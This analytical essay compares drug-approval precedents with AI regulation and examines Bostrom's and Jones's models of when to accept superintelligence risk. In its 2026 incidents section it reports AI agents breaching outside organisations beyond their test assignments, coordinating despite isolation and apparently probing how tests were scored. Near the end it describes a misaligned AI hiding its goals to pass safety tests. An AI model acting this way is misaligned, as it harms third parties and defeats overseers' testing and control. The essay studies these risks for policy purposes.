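For thirty years, regulators have approved some cancer drugs on promising early evidence and asked for proof of benefit later. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined the 46 cancer indications (counting each drug once for each cancer it treats) that the FDA approved this way from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43 per cent) had improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, 19 had not, and trials for the other 7 were still running.

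The FDA nevertheless gave full approval to 29 of the 46. Only 20 had shown a benefit to patients, so at least nine received full approval without showing one. Of all 48 conversions to full approval from 2013 to 2023, the agency based only 19 on longer survival and nearly all the others on surrogates, such as the time before a tumour grows. A drug could therefore receive its initial approval on one surrogate and its full approval on another.

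Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years at the start of their study period to 3.6 years by the end. Delays could still be long. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) describes a study of four withdrawn cancer indications, in which 12 to 113 months passed between approval and the first public news that a trial had failed.

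Patients who take a drug that fails its later trial are often worse off than if they had taken nothing. *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval* (Karas, 2025) calls such drugs "toxic placebos", because patients may suffer severe side effects and pay heavily for no benefit. Karas would keep accelerated approval but have drug companies finance a fund to compensate those patients. The paper describes failed drugs as a small fraction of the total, which fits the number the FDA has withdrawn but fits poorly with the number that Liu and colleagues found had never shown a benefit.

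Zettler and her colleagues explained why proof of benefit often comes late. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might not get it, and the company has little reason to finish a study that could end its sales. Both problems would be worse for AI. Demirer and colleagues had to use a comparison group from a year earlier because so many supposed non-users were privately using AI by the time of their study. A model's commercial life is also shorter than the 3.6 years that cancer drugs took to reach full approval, so a trial that long would end after people had stopped using the model.

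### The cost of waiting

Each month spent gathering evidence delays whatever benefits the product offers. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced AI models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The White House chief of staff soon softened the remark. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that the FDA's record should discourage anyone from regulating AI this way.

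Chilson's main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Chilson says experts estimate that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year, though he doesn't name their studies. He attributes the delays to the agency's incentives, since officials are blamed when an approved drug kills someone but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting.

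This argument dates from the early 1970s, when the pharmacologist William Wardell popularised the term "drug lag" after comparing the medicines available in Britain and the United States. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. Wardell's best-known case was practolol, a British beta blocker that he thought could save some 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, harm that had not shown up in the trials before approval.

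Chilson thinks delay would do more harm with AI than with drugs. A pill treats one disease, but a model has countless uses, most of them safe, and requiring approval would put them all behind "a bureaucratic gate". His examples include reading scans, spotting rare diseases, speeding up drug development and finding security holes. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. He also says large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones can't. Writers who expect AI to cure ageing think delay would do far more harm, but his argument doesn't depend on that expectation.

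Even tiny benefits add up across a billion users. If a new model gave each of them one more hour of healthy life a year than its predecessor, a three-month delay would lose them about 28,500 years in total. That is more than a third of the 76,164 years that Naci and colleagues credit to early access to cancer drugs over a decade among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. If every new model waited three months, the loss would recur with every release.

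However, a large total benefit doesn't raise the risk that any one user should accept. For someone with 40 healthy years ahead, an extra hour a year offsets an added risk of death of about 1 in 350,000 a year. A large benefit spread thinly over many people is therefore a good reason to release a very safe model quickly, but it doesn't justify the extra tolerance that the severity rule gives to a drug for a fatal cancer. The total also depends on how much the new model adds over the previous one, which nobody has measured. If it added one minute a year instead of an hour, users would lose about 475 years in total from the three-month delay. Most of the uses on Chilson's list would continue during the delay, because people would still have the previous model.

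Naci and colleagues applied trial results to cancer drugs' actual use and estimated that early access lengthened patients' lives overall, so some patients would have died sooner if regulators had always waited for full proof. But three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain, while 41 added no life and four shortened it. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, and more than half of its patients took drugs that hadn't been shown to extend survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that confirmatory studies finished faster for drugs with larger benefits and for drugs whose studies had begun before approval. Zettler and her colleagues argue that drug development takes as long as it does mostly because it is hard to find out whether a drug works, whatever the rules require.

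For AI, that difficulty is smaller in some respects. A developer that releases a model in stages could choose at random who gets it first and compare those users with people still on the previous version, which would measure the increment directly before the comparison group disappeared. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit as small as a hundredth of a standard deviation, it would need about 157,000 people in each group, and a company with a billion users could enrol them very quickly. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss most rare harms and benefits that build up slowly, like the gains He and colleagues saw growing over nine months of use. Chilson's objection about time applies much less to such a trial than to a ten-year drug programme. But a company has little reason to run one unless a regulator requires it, because the new model might turn out to help people no more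 than the old one.

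## When the harm falls on people who are not users

A trial that compares a new model's users with people still on the old one can measure only what the model does to its users. But a chatbot can help one person defraud another, and software agents can damage computers that belong to outsiders, meaning people who bear a product's risks without using it or agreeing to them. If an outsider gains nothing from the product, her break-even risk under the one-patient formula is zero. Drug regulators have nonetheless approved some medicines that endanger outsiders, with conditions.

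### Opioids

Opioids such as oxycodone relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. Patients share or sell their pills, and children find them in bathroom cabinets. About 17,000 Americans died in 2017 of overdoses involving prescription opioids, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some were taking their own medicine and others had chosen to take someone else's, but a child who swallows a grandparent's tablet did not knowingly choose to take the drug.

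The FDA asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, how it should count such harms. In *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), a National Academies committee found that the FDA had generally reviewed opioids like any other drug. It recommended counting the effects on patients' households, on people who buy diverted pills and on communities where addiction spreads. The FDA would estimate each effect as well as it could, along with the pain that patients would suffer without the drug, and if possible express them all in one unit, such as the QALY.

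Counting a drug's effects on everyone can strengthen the case for approving it as well as weaken it. The committee pointed out that it might be excellent policy to approve a new opioid that caused 500 overdose deaths a year if it cut deaths from other opioids by 5,000. An opioid that looked safer in a clinical trial could save fewer lives than another that displaced more of the dangerous pills already in circulation. The committee also cautioned that the best policy for the whole country might do unacceptable damage in a few regions, such as those with established trafficking routes and high unemployment.

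The severity rule usually gives seriously ill patients faster access to new drugs. But the committee advised against shortening the development of opioids except in extraordinary circumstances, because their effects on people other than the patient need full investigation. It also thought a new opioid was very unlikely to meet an unmet need.

The FDA already had the legal power to protect outsiders. In 2009 it learned that children had suffered serious side effects after touching the skin of patients who used testosterone gel. It required a boxed warning and a risk programme with fuller instructions, the first such programme meant only to protect someone other than the patient. It set much stricter terms for fast-acting fentanyl, a single dose of which can kill a child. The drug treats cancer pain that breaks through a patient's regular opioids. Doctors may prescribe it only to patients whose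 bodies already tolerate opioids, and must document that they have warned the patient about the danger to children and about safe storage. The FDA allowed these patients an exceptionally dangerous drug because their pain is so severe, but under controls that most opioid patients don't face.

Patients can lose a drug because of the harm it does to others, as happened with Opana ER, a long-acting opioid from Endo Pharmaceuticals. In 2012 Endo changed the tablet to make it harder to snort or inject. People who abused it then shifted from snorting to injecting, and HIV and hepatitis C spread among them. Peters and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 2016) counted 181 HIV infections in one outbreak centred on an Indiana community of about 4,200 people. In March 2017 the FDA's outside experts voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. In June the agency asked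 Endo to stop selling it, the first time it had tried to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse (FDA, 2017). Endo agreed on 6 July (The Rheumatologist, 2017).

Patients who took Opana ER as directed did not cause the outbreak, and the drug still relieved their pain. But they could switch to other opioids, so most of them probably lost little. The case therefore doesn't show what the FDA would do if a drug that spread disease among other people were its patients' only treatment.

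Two years later the FDA set out a general approach in *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), a draft guidance for manufacturers. The agency said it would weigh risks to both patients and "nonpatients", including children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home. It asks companies for data on how people abuse similar drugs, drawn from emergency departments, poison control centres, police records and internet forums. The FDA compares a new opioid's effect on public health with that of painkillers already on sale, so it doesn't count existing dangers against the new drug. It also doesn't require the new drug to be better than existing treatments.

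Under this approach, patients' pain justifies approving opioids that put other people at risk. In return, the companies must pay for courses on pain treatment and offer them to health workers. This condition is weak because the National Academies committee found conflicting evidence on whether such programmes change what doctors prescribe. The current version of the approach, FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), is still a draft. *Beyond Individual Patients*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, observed that the FDA seemed to have only grudgingly used its power to consider wider public health.

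### Pig kidneys

In the United States about 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney, and surgeons have begun to transplant kidneys from gene-edited pigs. The recipient's immune system has to be weak enough to tolerate the organ, so a virus carried in the organ could adapt to the recipient and then spread to other people. The US Public Health Service guideline on animal-to-human transplants, which the FDA publishes, lists patients' close contacts and the general public among those at risk.

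Scientists worried most about retroviruses whose genes form part of the pig's own DNA, because even a pig raised in a sterile building carries them. In 1997, after laboratory experiments showed that some of these viruses could infect human cells, the FDA halted trials of pig tissue until companies could test for them. Paradis and colleagues, writing in Science in 1999, examined 160 people who had received living pig tissue and found no infection. That was reassuring, but a sample of 160 can rule out only a risk above about 2 per cent per patient, with 95 per cent confidence. Screening can also miss other viruses. The first person to receive a gene-edited pig heart, in Baltimore in 2022, died two months later, and doctors found a pig virus in the organ that earlier tests had missed. Nobody found any sign that the virus had spread to other people.

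Regulators have let the transplants go ahead in small numbers and under long supervision. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pig kidney transplant trial begins at NYU Langone* describes EXPAND, the first formal US trial, which will monitor patients for 24 weeks after surgery and then follow them for life, partly to screen for animal infections. People in medical research can normally leave a study at any time, but a transplant recipient who stops being monitored may endanger others. According to a 2025 Federal Register notice, the Public Health Service guideline also recommends keeping certain records and specimens for 50 years so that officials can trace an infection that appears decades later.

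Some restrictions also apply to people who never had the operation. The FDA has advised blood centres to refuse donations indefinitely from recipients and their close contacts. Recipients are expected to tell their partners and families about the infection risk and how to reduce it. Partners can then decide how to live with the risk, but strangers the recipient meets have no way to learn of it.

The trials admit only patients with grave need. EXPAND will enrol 50 people with end-stage kidney disease. Its sponsor, United Therapeutics, began a second 50-person trial, EXTEND, in June 2026. According to Clinical Trials Finder's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the GGTA1 KO Thymokidney*, EXTEND accepts people who can't have a human kidney and people on the waiting list who are more likely to die or go without a human kidney than to get one in time. Even among patients with grave need,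 EXPAND excludes those whose history suggests they wouldn't follow its requirements, including some with recent addiction or little social support, according to the trial registry entry that Veeva reproduces. This rule protects patients, because missed doses of medicine can destroy the kidney, and it also protects everyone they might infect.

Companies differ in how much they reduce the danger in the pig itself. The EXPAND kidney has ten gene edits, which NYU Langone Health describes as preventing rejection and limiting the organ's growth. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *Pig Kidney Transplants in Humans*, a rival kidney from eGenesis has 69 edits, 59 of which disable the retroviruses. eGenesis has supplied it to five patients since March 2024 under the FDA's expanded access programme for seriously ill people, and expects to start a formal trial in early 2027. One of the five,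 Tim Andrews, received a pig kidney in January 2025 and a human one a year later, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. The pig kidney kept him off dialysis for about nine months.

Because kidney failure is so severe, regulators have allowed about a hundred trial patients and a handful of others to receive pig kidneys, even though this imposes a small, unmeasured risk on the public. They haven't approved pig kidneys for general sale, and the evidence from these patients will affect whether they ever do.

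### Adding outsiders to the formula

Pig kidneys go only to people who badly need them. Antibiotics are a closer parallel to general-purpose AI because they have both serious and trivial uses. Doctors prescribe them for pneumonia, but farmers have also fed them to healthy animals to speed their growth. Each use gives resistant bacteria another chance to multiply and spread, which slightly raises the risk that the drug will fail someone else.

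The National Academies committee recounts that the FDA announced in 1977 that it would withdraw approval for using penicillin and tetracycline in livestock production, then struggled for decades to prove that the practice harmed people. In 2003 the agency shifted the burden of proof to the makers of new animal antibiotics, who had to show "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health". Congress, by contrast, eased approval of some antibiotics for sick people in 2016. It created a special route for drugs that meet an unmet need, on condition that the label tells doctors the drug is for a limited population.

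A version of the break-even formula shows why the two groups deserve different treatment. Suppose M people use a product and each gains g life-years. With probability p, the product also causes a disaster in which N outsiders lose L life-years each. The expected gains exceed the expected losses if:

p < (M × g) / (N × L)

In an invented example, one million people in grave need gain 0.1 life-years each (about five weeks), or 100,000 in total. In a disaster, one million non-users would lose 40 life-years each, or 40 million in total. The expected harm equals the benefit when the probability of disaster is 100,000 divided by 40 million, or 0.25 per cent. If another 100 million people use the product for trivial purposes and gain 0.0001 life-years each (about 53 minutes), the benefit grows by 10,000 life-years and the break-even probability rises only to 0.275 per cent.

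The risk itself may rise much faster. If each user is equally likely to cause the disaster, whether by malice or by accident, its probability grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. The table uses an assumed probability of 0.01 per cent when only the needy have the product.

| | One million needy users | Needy users plus 100 million trivial users |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain (life-years) | 100,000 | 110,000 |
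| Break-even probability | 0.25% | 0.275% |
| Assumed probability of disaster | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Expected loss (life-years) | 4,000 | 404,000 |

Serving only the needy produces 25 times as much benefit as expected harm. Serving everyone produces nearly four times as much expected harm as benefit, even though every user gains something. Each needy person's use justifies adding up to 1 in 400 million to the probability of disaster, while each trivial use justifies adding at most 1 in 400 billion.

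If the risk doesn't depend on the number of users, as when a thief might steal the model from its developer, people who use the model for trivial purposes add no risk and their benefits count in full. A fixed probability of 0.26 per cent would then be slightly too high for the needy users alone but acceptable once everyone else is included. A regulator therefore has to know where the risk comes from before deciding whether wide release makes it worse.

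The formula also counts a year lost by an outsider as equal to a year gained by a user, which many people would reject. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in Science in 1969 that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Later researchers disputed his figure and found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the difference. If a regulator counted outsiders' losses a thousand times as heavily, the limit in the example would fall from 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400, to 1 in 400,000.

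### The incidents of 2026

Until recently the danger that AI agents posed to outsiders was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents' main aim had been to find out how the test was scored.

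On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has studied similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web reported its results in September 2026. The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

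The real break-ins happened during the developers' own tests. In drug development, people in early trials volunteer for the risk, and approval decides whether anyone else will face it. A rule that applied only when a company asked to sell a model would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The controls on pig kidneys are a better precedent because they protect the public starting with the first trial patient. The break-ins also mean that part of the risk doesn't depend on how many customers a model has, although agents with many users could add to it.

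### A probability nobody has measured

The incidents show that outsiders face some risk, but not how likely a disaster is. A regulator would need to know how many tests the company ran and how many breaches it failed to notice to turn the four disclosed breaches into a rate. Even then, it would be a rate of computer intrusions. No intrusion has yet led to thousands of deaths, so there is no data on how often that happens. The AI Security Institute's percentages are closer to a true frequency, but they come from a simulation with the safeguards off and don't show how often a deployed model would meet such a situation.

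Carpenter and Ezell describe this problem as Knightian uncertainty, in which decision-makers have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. They add that AI risks may spread beyond the person who uses the product. The risks of some medicines can spread too, but specialists in infectious disease usually know at least some of the warning signs.

A clean record is weak evidence against rare disasters. If a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that the probability of disaster was below 0.25 per cent per release, it would need about 1,200 releases without one. After 50 uneventful releases, it could rule out only probabilities above about 6 per cent at the same confidence level. These calculations assume every release carries the same risk, but new models can do things that old ones couldn't.

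A regulator could ask experts instead. Suppose one puts the probability at 0.01 per cent and another at 10 per cent. With the 0.275 per cent limit from the example, the regulator should refuse the model if it gives the second expert's estimate more than about 2.7 per cent of the weight. The decision then depends almost entirely on how much the regulator trusts the second expert, and neither expert can point to past disasters to show who is right. Entering an average of their estimates in the formula would give a precise figure without better evidence behind it.

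The size of the disaster is just as uncertain. If it killed all eight billion people alive and each lost 40 years of life, the benefit to the million needy users would justify accepting a probability of only about 1 in 3 million, even without counting future generations.

Some statisticians would reply that a regulator can't avoid choosing a number, because approving the model for its expected benefits treats the probability as below the limit, and refusing treats it as above. That is a good reason to state the assumption openly, but it doesn't make the assumption reliable enough to justify accepting a larger risk for a larger benefit. With pig tissue, the FDA stopped the trials until it could test for the virus, and then limited the number of people who could start an epidemic, rather than guessing at the probability of one.

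### What outsiders can ask for

If a patient's need can't justify endangering other people, perhaps their consent can. Some critics of AI developers, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, demand this consent. But if a company needed consent from everyone at risk, any one person could veto the product, and the rule would also forbid cars and power stations. Governments usually consent on their citizens' behalf, through laws and regulators that voters can influence. This works fairly well for opioids, whose harms fall mostly in the country that approves them. It works less well for a virus or an AI model that can cross borders, because an American regulator doesn't answer to people in Kenya.

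Another reply is to compensate the people harmed. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society may allow some risky acts if those who commit them pay for the harm they cause. Drug companies have agreed to pay American states and towns more than $50 billion over the opioid epidemic, though the money arrived years late and can't help the dead. The United States collects money for vaccine injuries in advance, through a 75-cent tax on each dose. Similar funds could cover the cost of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

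Insurers couldn't cover the disaster in the example. If society values a life-year at $100,000, the loss of 40 million life-years comes to $4 trillion. Insurers also rely on most customers not claiming at once, and here they all would. American nuclear operators, who face a milder version of this problem, share a pool of about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that amount. Outsiders bear any loss above such a cap.

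Compulsory insurance would still give developers a reason to reduce the danger, because a safer company would pay a lower premium. The fair premium for a 0.25 per cent chance of losing $4 trillion is $10 billion, the same as the value of the needy users' benefits. But the insurer would have to estimate the probability too. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes a way around this. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so developers would pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they could still afford to. Juries would have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been, which is also an unmeasured probability, though they would be judging an actual event.

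In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. This right can be overridden only if exposing a person to risk is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving is the standard example. Each driver endangers everyone else on the road, but each also benefits from a society where people can drive. The person at risk must share in the benefit, however large it is for other people.

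Pig kidney transplants can probably meet this condition in a country where anyone whose kidneys fail could receive one. A person there who accepts a tiny risk from other people's transplants also gains protection in case she falls ill herself. The transplants are harder to defend to someone in a country where patients can't even get dialysis, because a new virus could spread to her even though she couldn't get a pig kidney if she needed one.

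In the AI example, a 0.25 per cent chance of losing 40 life-years is an average loss of 0.1 life-years for each outsider. To meet the condition, she would need to gain at least about five weeks of healthy life from other people's use of the product, which is as much as the users in grave need gain. She might get it through cheaper medicines or safer software, but the developer would have to show that such benefits reach her, and evidence of users' gains would not be enough.

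Hansson's condition doesn't settle what counts as the system. If a developer defined it as technological progress in general, almost any risk would pass, because nearly everyone alive has gained from that progress. Few risks would pass if an opponent defined it as a single model. A regulator could define it as the products that create the danger, together with the benefits that depend on them. Past gains from vaccines and electricity then couldn't justify the risk from a new AI model, but a new treatment that the model helped to develop could count as a benefit for the people able to get it.

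## The argument that human mortality is the grave illness

Under Hansson's condition, a person exposed to a risk must share in the benefit. One proposed benefit of AI, a treatment for mortality, could reach everyone alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats mortality as a fatal illness and compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for it. If the comparison holds, all of humanity is gravely ill and the severity rule allows an extraordinary risk. Bostrom's earlier work did much to spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction, so few people expected this argument from him.

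### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom is replying to people who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban. He argues that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since disease, ageing and other causes already kill about 170,000 people a day. Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The operation might kill her that day, but without it she faces a small daily risk that eventually kills her.

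His simplest calculation applies the break-even formula, 1 − V0/V1, to everyone at once. V0 is 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For V1, he supposes that superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives people another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that V1 was 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

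The general version uses yearly death rates before and after the launch (m0 and m1) and the quality of life before and after it (q0 and q1). Launching immediately raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below:

1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 33 to 67 per cent in the 60-year case, but only from 97 to 98.6 per cent in the 1,400-year case, because it was already close to 100 per cent.

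Bostrom has since said that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model gives only the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy, compared with never launching.

### When to operate

A patient can postpone surgery until surgeons become more skilful, and humanity could likewise delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Meanwhile, people keep dying at 2.5 per cent a year, the rate that corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. The formulas in his appendix imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

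(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Here r is the rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 if it drops by 10 per cent a year. At the best time to launch, the expected life saved by another year of safety work equals the expected life lost to another year of ordinary deaths. If the risk drops by 10 per cent a year, it is about 19 per cent at launch. The table gives the best waiting time for several starting risks and rates of progress.

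| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a modest pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and needn't last long if it is very fast. For example, if a 50 per cent risk of universal death falls by only 1 per cent a year, existing people maximise their expected years of life by launching at once.

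Bostrom then adds further assumptions. In the case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, valuing each future year 3 per cent less than the one before lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that superintelligence might provide then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value additional years less the more of them they have, at a rate drawn from studies in health economics, it rises to about 8.4 years. In all these cases, the risk at launch is between 15 and 25 per cent.

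Discounting has a larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and with no improvement in the quality of life, the break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends largely on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as highly as a year of life now.

Safety research may also speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. On these assumptions, it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends on his assumptions about the speed of safety research, which are guesses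 because nobody has ever worked on such a system.

The pause would also allow testing. In his last model, the system's true risk is unknown but equally likely to be any of seven values, which range from 1 to 99 per cent and average 50 per cent. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. If the system passed one test at the outset, the average estimate of its risk would fall from 50 to about 20 per cent. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can reveal a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

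### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

A single launch date can't suit everyone. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Under Bostrom's formula, someone expected to live another five years should want the launch once the risk is below 65 per cent, while someone expected to live another 60 years should want to wait until it is below 13 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first person would choose to launch today and the second would wait nearly 13 years. By then, the first would have about an 8 per cent chance of being alive.

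Bostrom's argument applies the severity rule explicitly. Sick and elderly people can accept more risk because they have less to lose and can't wait for the risk to fall. Poor and miserable people also have less to lose, and they have more to gain if life is much better after the launch. Bostrom adds that many public policy analysts give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. If a government did this, the best launch date for the whole population would probably be earlier than in his other calculations.

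But prioritarians must decide who is worst off, and Bostrom considers four ways of counting age. The case for an earlier launch grows stronger if the worst-off are the people with the fewest years left or, at least in rich countries, those whose whole lives will be shortest. It grows weaker if people who have already lived longer count as better off, which Bostrom thinks is a mistake. It also grows weaker if a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view the best launch date is much later, because the young have the strongest claim and an early launch might kill them before they reach 70. Bostrom rejects this view too, arguing that old age seems unattractive mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at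 most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Drug regulators can approve a toxic cancer drug for dying patients without endangering anyone else, because they can withhold it from healthy 20-year-olds. Nobody could launch superintelligence only for people with five years to live. Even if the old and sick have the strongest claim, giving them priority would therefore impose the level of risk accepted for them on everyone.

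### How much risk wealth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024), the Stanford economist Jones (2023) first considers AI that makes people richer without curing anything. He supposes that consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while people use the AI, and that each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. He then calculates how long they should keep using it.

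His answer depends on the ratio between the value of a year of life and a year's consumption. In the United States the ratio is about six, since Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because another year of life becomes worth more to them than extra consumption. They should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example. How long this takes depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value.

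| Utility curve | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Risk aversion of 2 (extra consumption loses value faster) | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Risk aversion of 3 (faster still) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones called it surprising that people with the logarithmic curve would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But if the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the stopping ratio would be five. Americans have already passed that ratio, so even people with the logarithmic curve should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

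People would accept more risk if AI also reduced deaths from disease. Jones notes that gains in life expectancy are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value in the way that extra consumption does. If AI halved death rates, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25 per cent. Unless their utility is close to logarithmic, people should therefore accept at most a few per cent for wealth alone, and Bostrom's much higher figures depend on AI extending people's lives. The benefits that researchers have so far measured in general use, such as faster programming, mostly justify only the lower figures.

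### The argument under a drug regulator's conditions

The table below changes one assumption at a time in Bostrom's basic timing model, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year and no discounting.

| Change to the model | Launching now beats never launching if risk is below | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 33% | 6% | 20 years |
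| Only a 1% chance that a safe launch extends life at all | 25% | 5% | 22 years |
| Ordinary medicine raises remaining life from 40 to 100 years | 93% | 8% | 17 years |
| Failure is as bad as success is good | 49% | 9% | 16 years |

In every row, launching eventually is better than never launching, and the best plan still accepts a risk of at least 5 per cent. But the case for launching quickly is fragile, because each change adds at least six years to the wait.

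The benefit is a conjecture. The figure of 1,400 years assumes that ageing stops and that a 20-year-old's death rate then continues indefinitely, although no treatment has ever stopped ageing in people. Even accelerated approval would require better evidence. In the break-even formula, a large enough promised benefit can outweigh almost any doubt. If the chance that a safe launch extends life is only one in ten, the limit is still 77 per cent. If life extension after a safe launch were certain, promising 14,000 years instead of 1,400 would raise the limit to 99.7 per cent. The boldest and least testable claim would therefore justify the most risk. Drug regulators require evidence partly to prevent developers from justifying risk with untested claims.

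Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-ageing drugs could push the best launch date back considerably. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, complained that he had modelled the consequences of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it was. His reply gave no estimate. He said longevity research had been slow so far, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which was a reason to hold any pause as late as possible. That possibility also weakens the comparison with surgery. If specialised AI can find the drugs, the patient has another treatment available, and the severity rule allows less risk when the alternatives are better.

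Surgeons and regulators also learn from the first patients, as the FDA did with natalizumab, but regulators couldn't learn from a launch that killed everyone. Bostrom says that deployment would probably be gradual, and if so, regulators might see trouble in time. Otherwise they would have to rely on testing the system itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) might hide its goals and abilities. This would undermine the testing model, in which dangerous systems usually fail. If a dangerous system could pass every test, passing would not be evidence of safety, and the estimated risk would stay at 50 per cent instead of falling to 20.

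Finally, a failed launch might lead to something worse than death. Some LessWrong readers feared that whoever controlled the technology could keep everyone else in servitude for centuries. In the table's last row, failure means 1,400 years as bad as the good years would be good, which halves the limit. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might instead spare many or all people, in which case humanity could tolerate a higher risk of misalignment than his figures for universal death suggest. Some people might also be unable to get the treatment, and they would be outsiders with a break-even risk of zero.

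### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, a position he calls the person-affecting perspective. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. This choice matters more than any in the table, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

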